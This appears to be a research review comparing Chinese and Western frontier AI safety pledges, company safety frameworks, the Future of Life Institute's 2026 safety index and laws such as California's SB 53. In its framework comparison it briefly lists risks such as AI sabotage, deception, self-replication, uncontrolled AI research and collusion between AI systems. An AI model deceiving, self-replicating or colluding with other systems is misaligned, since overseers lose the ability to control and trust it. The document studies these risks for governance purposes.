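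The companies' own tests would be the best evidence. CAICT's request in early 2025 covered the structure of safety teams and the datasets companies use for safety evaluation. If CAICT published the replies, a researcher could code each test by the harm it is meant to detect. Counting the questions would not be enough, because a company may need thousands to check for political content but only a few long trials to find out whether a model can help build a weapon. The company's response to a failed test would be more informative. Singer's reading would gain support if a signatory had delayed a release because its model gave useful advice on pathogens, and Colville's would if only political failures had ever delayed one.

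CAICT has published much less than this. Its website summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI describes this summary as relatively generic and lacking detail about individual companies. Concordia promotes AI safety in China, and its chief executive welcomed the Seoul commitments, so it had no obvious reason to play down the Chinese companies' efforts.

### The revision of July 2025

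The revised Chinese pledge gives each side a little more evidence. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and the exchange of best practices. The sixth now calls for preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", without defining them. At the session where CnAISDA released the text, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. If "high-risk scenarios" was meant to include these dangers, the new wording is closer to that of the Seoul commitments.

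But the revised sixth commitment no longer mentions AI agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". The 2024 version committed companies to assessing such elements in agents and robots, which was the closest the pledge came to addressing the fear that AI could escape human control. Coders could therefore record more concern about misuse and less about loss of control. Concordia judges that, overall, the revision puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety.

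The English wording of the first commitment also changed, from "safety and security risk management" to "security and safety risk management", although the Chinese text did not. Coders could mistake this translator's decision for a shift towards security.

Accounts of who supports the revision differ. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments. But according to Concordia AI, CAICT's website lists the original 17 signatories, which would include DeepSeek, and five new ones, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The July text may not have required companies to sign again, so DeepSeek's absence from an event or a later list is weak evidence that it withdrew.

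### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the Chinese ones because they require each company to publish a document by a set date. Shortly after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the first 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met them.

The record had improved ten months later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December. The results below group the signatories by home country.

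| Home country | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** |

The American exceptions were Inflection AI and IBM. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing that METR counted. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but a company that signed a pledge about frontier AI cannot easily use that as a reason for publishing nothing.

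The figures for China cover only three companies, two of which signed days before the deadline. They are consistent with the assessment by Singer and co-authors in AI Frontiers that compliance was "patchy" worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. That assessment is more cautious than the article of January 2025 in which Singer hoped that Chinese companies would publish frameworks alongside Western ones.

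Sources disagree about whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a November 2025 table, lists its framework as published and partly implemented. METR listed none in December 2025, and the institute's July 2026 table lists Zhipu as not having published one. The institute's earlier entry was probably wrong or based on a different kind of document, though a researcher comparing its two tables could conclude that Zhipu withdrew a framework.

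### The 2026 assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the latest broad assessment of companies in both countries. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. These are the results for the companies most relevant to the two pledges.

| Company | Signed Seoul | Signed Chinese pledge | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
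|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | D− | D− |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | F | F |

None of the 37 indicators covers the Chinese commitments, so the index lists Alibaba and DeepSeek as "not signed" and has no entry for the pledge they did sign. Adding one might not change their grades much, because they have published little about carrying out the pledge. But the omission makes them look as if they had made no safety promises. The reviewers say the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This partly supports Colville's approach, because it suggests that outsiders can learn more about these companies from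 the rules they follow than from their pledges.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey, so their grades are based on public evidence. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could make the same complaint.

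The index also found that publishing a framework had not secured the strongest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model above the company's own threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a weaker policy is not automatically a breach. But a company that went ahead with a model above its threshold because a rival had done so would break that promise.

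Singer found that the main difference between the two pledges was their red lines, and this retreat makes that difference smaller in practice. A study that coded only the 2024 texts would miss the change.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The institute reports that these offers would take effect only if several companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The Chinese pledge has no clause under which its signatories would stop. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted such a clause when they signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not accepted one.

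## Company policies and frontier safety frameworks

Besides signing pledges, AI companies publish terms of use, reports on their models and sometimes detailed safety frameworks. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared some of these company texts with government rules. The researchers built one list of risks from 24 documents, then checked how well two Chinese companies' policies matched a Chinese regulation. President Trump has since revoked the study's only American government text, so its findings are now mostly of historical interest. The method is still worth understanding because figures like the study's best-known result are easy to misread.

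### One list from 24 documents

Of the eight government documents, five were Chinese, two were from the European Union and one was Biden's Executive Order 14110. The other 16 documents were terms of use, licences or similar policies that set out what people may not do with a model. They came from nine developers, of which only DeepSeek and Baidu were Chinese.

The researchers read every document line by line and wrote down each risk, without using language models. They then merged entries that described the same risk in different words. For example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, while Google's barred the unlicensed practice of any profession. Both went into a category for advice in heavily regulated industries. The finished list has four levels: 4 broad areas, 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 specific risks.

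This approach suits a comparison with China better than a codebook like AGORA's, which was written in advance from mostly American sources. For example, "subverting state power" has its own entry in the list because it appears in Chinese texts. But the total of 314 overstates how many separate risks the researchers found. They got 60 entries by combining each type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, and 72 privacy entries in a similar way. Together, these make up 42 percent of the list.

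Most of the comparisons use the 45 categories. A policy got full credit for a category if it named at least one specific risk within it, and half credit if it mentioned the subject only in general terms. Some of the government totals need rechecking. The paper counts 20 categories in the American order in one place and 16 in another. It also reports that China, the United States and the EU share seven categories, but names ten.

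### What 90 percent coverage means

China's Interim Measures on generative AI mention risks in 20 of the 45 categories in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. The paper reports that DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each cover more than 90 percent of these 20, with gaps in unsafe autonomous systems and in advice in heavily regulated industries. A company that missed both categories completely would cover 18 of the 20, or exactly 90 percent, so the result probably includes half credits or a gap that only one company had.

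The figure shows that the companies' policies mention most of the subjects in the regulation, but it doesn't measure how strict the policies are. For instance, the list contains 11 kinds of harassment. No company's policy named more than six, but naming just one would earn full credit. A ban that closes a user's account after one offence would also count the same as a ban with no stated penalty.

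The Interim Measures mainly regulate providers, whereas terms of use restrict what users may do. If DeepSeek's terms forbid discriminatory content, the company has passed the rule on to its users, but its model may still produce such content. Both companies also tell users to "bear all risks" of using the service. A company could therefore have high coverage while taking little responsibility.

The figure also does not show whether the companies enforce their policies. Enforcement is especially hard when people can download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer cannot see what they do with it. DeepSeek's platform terms cover nearly all of the 17 categories of harmful content, but its licence for a downloadable model covers only five in detail. A coder could therefore find DeepSeek strict or lax depending on which text was in the corpus.

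The researchers left out the policies of Alibaba and 01.AI because they were too general to add anything to the list of risks. That is reasonable when building such a list, but it means the 90 percent figure describes two Chinese companies with unusually detailed policies. The researchers also point out that broader coverage isn't always better. For example, DeepSeek and Baidu were the only companies whose policies covered "disrupting social order", a category that includes grounds for political censorship.

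### Four kinds of company text

The study also excluded frontier safety frameworks, because they guide a company's decisions about releasing a model and do not restrict users. Other comparisons often group all company documents together, although they serve different purposes.

| Document | Usual authors | Main readers | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Lawyers and policy staff | Users | Little, since most of the duties fall on users |
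| Model report | The team that built the model | Researchers and customers | Usually nothing, since it describes work already done |
| White paper | Policy or communications staff | Regulators, clients and the public | Usually nothing specific |
| Frontier safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with executives' approval | Governments, researchers and the public | Tests and safeguards for future models, though the company can revise them |

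The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first frontier safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. The forum, an industry body, describes the frameworks as a layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, on top of a company's general risk policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

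Comparing an American framework with a Chinese model report would mean comparing a plan with a record of results. Even two model reports can be hard to compare. Anthropic and Zhipu both reported scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic's score as part of a risk assessment but not Zhipu's score of 43.2 percent, apparently because Zhipu reported it to show what its model could do. A codebook therefore needs one code for running a test and another for using the result to decide whether a release is safe.

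### An American and a Chinese framework

The closest Chinese counterpart to an American company's framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which two research organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory (a state-backed institute) and Concordia AI, published in July 2025. The laboratory applied it to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

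Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a suitable American text, but it changes often. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's summary of version 3.2, from April. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still has sections on risk reports, external review and commitments related to competitors.

| | Anthropic | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception; self-replication; collusion between AI systems |
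| Thresholds | Levels of capability, mostly in words | "Yellow lines" as early warnings, "red lines" for intolerable risk |
| Tests | Evaluations of each threat, including trials by outside experts | Evaluations in all seven areas |
| Response | Stronger safeguards and regular risk reports; delay if needed while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development, deployment or both |
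| Who decides | Chief executive and "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The developer that adopts the framework |
| Language | English | English for the report on its use |

The Chinese text looks stricter about red lines because the suspension does not depend on what competitors do, but a coder should record it as a recommendation from research bodies. Anthropic would lose money by pausing, whereas the laboratory and Concordia wrote guidance for developers in general. A company would lose money under that guidance only if it adopted it. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no frameworks of their own by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Chinese text is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

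The row on risks is misleading in the other direction. Anthropic's policy has no section on cyberattacks or manipulation because the company covers them in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Someone who read only the policy could conclude that cyberattacks are treated more seriously in the Chinese framework.

Thresholds with similar names may also lead to different actions. The nearest American equivalent of a yellow line is Google DeepMind's "alert threshold", which indicates that a model may soon reach a "Critical Capability Level". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The Chinese framework calls for suspension at a red line, the apparent counterpart of the critical level. At the critical level, DeepMind's framework calls for stronger security and a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the remaining risk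 is acceptable, after which the company can still release the model.

Test results from the two countries are more alike than the rules. Chen and colleagues found that no model had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. In 2026, Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and kept strong safeguards in place. These results suggest that researchers in both countries find it hard to establish how much a model would help someone make such a weapon. They aren't evidence of a shared standard, because the models and tests were different.

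A general framework cannot establish who makes the final decision inside a company, which is one of the most useful things to know about an American company. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that competitors already pose. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, but a board committee can reverse their decision.

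### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic (2026) calls its scaling policy voluntary, but the company published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, under California's SB 53. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the California law requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

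California requires developers to publish a safety framework, but they still choose their own thresholds, so it would be inaccurate to write that the state requires them to stop at a red line. Because a company must comply with what it publishes, the law may also give it a reason to make vaguer promises in the required framework than in a voluntary one. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

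Legal definitions have also given familiar words a second meaning. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's compliance framework follows this definition, but its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for far more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The same term can therefore mean different things in two English documents from the same company. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

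In China, companies instead report to the regulator through the filings required by the country's generative AI rules. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered, but the companies' assessments are generally not public. The filings also differ in purpose from the American frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks as of mid-2026.

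Suppose an American and a Chinese company ran the same 20 safety tests, but the American company published a summary and the Chinese one sent its results only to the CAC. A researcher relying on public documents would count 20 tests for one and none for the other. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* examines how China could extend its existing rules on generative AI to require tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that increase with risk. Even if Chinese law moved closer to California's in this way, foreign researchers would still have no frameworks to read if companies reported those tests only in their filings.

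### How an index scores missing documents

These gaps affect a company's rating in the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Reviewers grade each company in six domains, weighing the evidence within each domain as they see fit, and the institute averages the results. On the scale for safety frameworks, an F means a company has no credible framework. Zhipu and Alibaba scored slightly above an F, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

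The institute gave reviewers text from other pledges in place of the missing frameworks. For the three Chinese companies, the grading sheet quotes clauses from the Chinese safety pledge, marked for reference only. For Mistral, which also has no framework, it quotes the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed those too, but its column omits them, so reviewers saw only the weaker of its two pledges there.

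A low grade for a missing framework is fair in a domain about published frameworks, but it is harder to justify in the risk assessment domain, which is meant to cover the tests that companies actually carry out. There, the index in effect treats undisclosed tests as tests that were not done. The sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek and Alibaba under biological and cyber risks, and both companies got an F for the domain. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice, but a single letter grade does not show that uncertainty.

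Alibaba's overall score of 0.87 is the average of six domains. If its F for risk assessment counted as zero, leaving that domain out would raise the average to roughly (6 × 0.87) / 5 = 1.04, and the grade from D− to D. The rise would be smaller if some reviewers had given that domain a few points. An index could publish both scores to show readers how much of a low grade comes from missing information.

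Chinese companies do better where the evidence depends less on what they disclose. In the current harms domain, which includes outside tests of models, incidents and military use, Alibaba and Zhipu got a C−, ahead of Meta and xAI. One of those tests, AIR-Bench, turns the risk list from the 2024 study into prompts for models. It measures how a model responds to a risky request rather than whether its developer has a policy on it, which partly makes up for the weakness of the original coverage figures.

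Legal duties are harder to grade consistently. Reviewers received summaries of Chinese, American and European rules, but no instruction on how much credit to give a company for following the law. The index describes the three Chinese companies' ratings as largely reflecting their regulatory environment, so they evidently received some credit for legal compliance. Anthropic also wrote its compliance framework in response to a legal duty, but reviewers could read its thresholds and safeguards in detail. A company's grade therefore benefits more when the law requires it to publish information than when it only has to file it with regulators. For each practice, a fairer grading sheet would record separately whether the law requires it, whether there is evidence that the company does it, and whether the answer is unknown.

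The institute used some Chinese-language sources, and one of its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at a university in Beijing. In its methods section, it promises consistent searches for all companies but does not say in which languages. Its summary of Chinese law lists the Interim Measures on generative AI twice, under two English translations of the title, and does the same with a set of ethical norms from 2021. A reviewer who did not know the Chinese titles could count four documents instead of two.

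A company can fill some gaps for reviewers by answering the institute's survey. Zhipu reported in its response that it had a safety centre with more than ten technical staff. DeepSeek may have a similar team, but it did not respond.

Score changes between editions need the same caution. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index to 0.47 in July 2026. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on current harms and a new reviewer, and assessed a newer DeepSeek model. The fall could reflect any of these differences or a change in the company's conduct.

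A company's practice can also change before it publishes a policy. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages rather than giving everyone full access at once. This came three months after the index's evidence cutoff. A coder who looked only for a published framework would miss the staged release.
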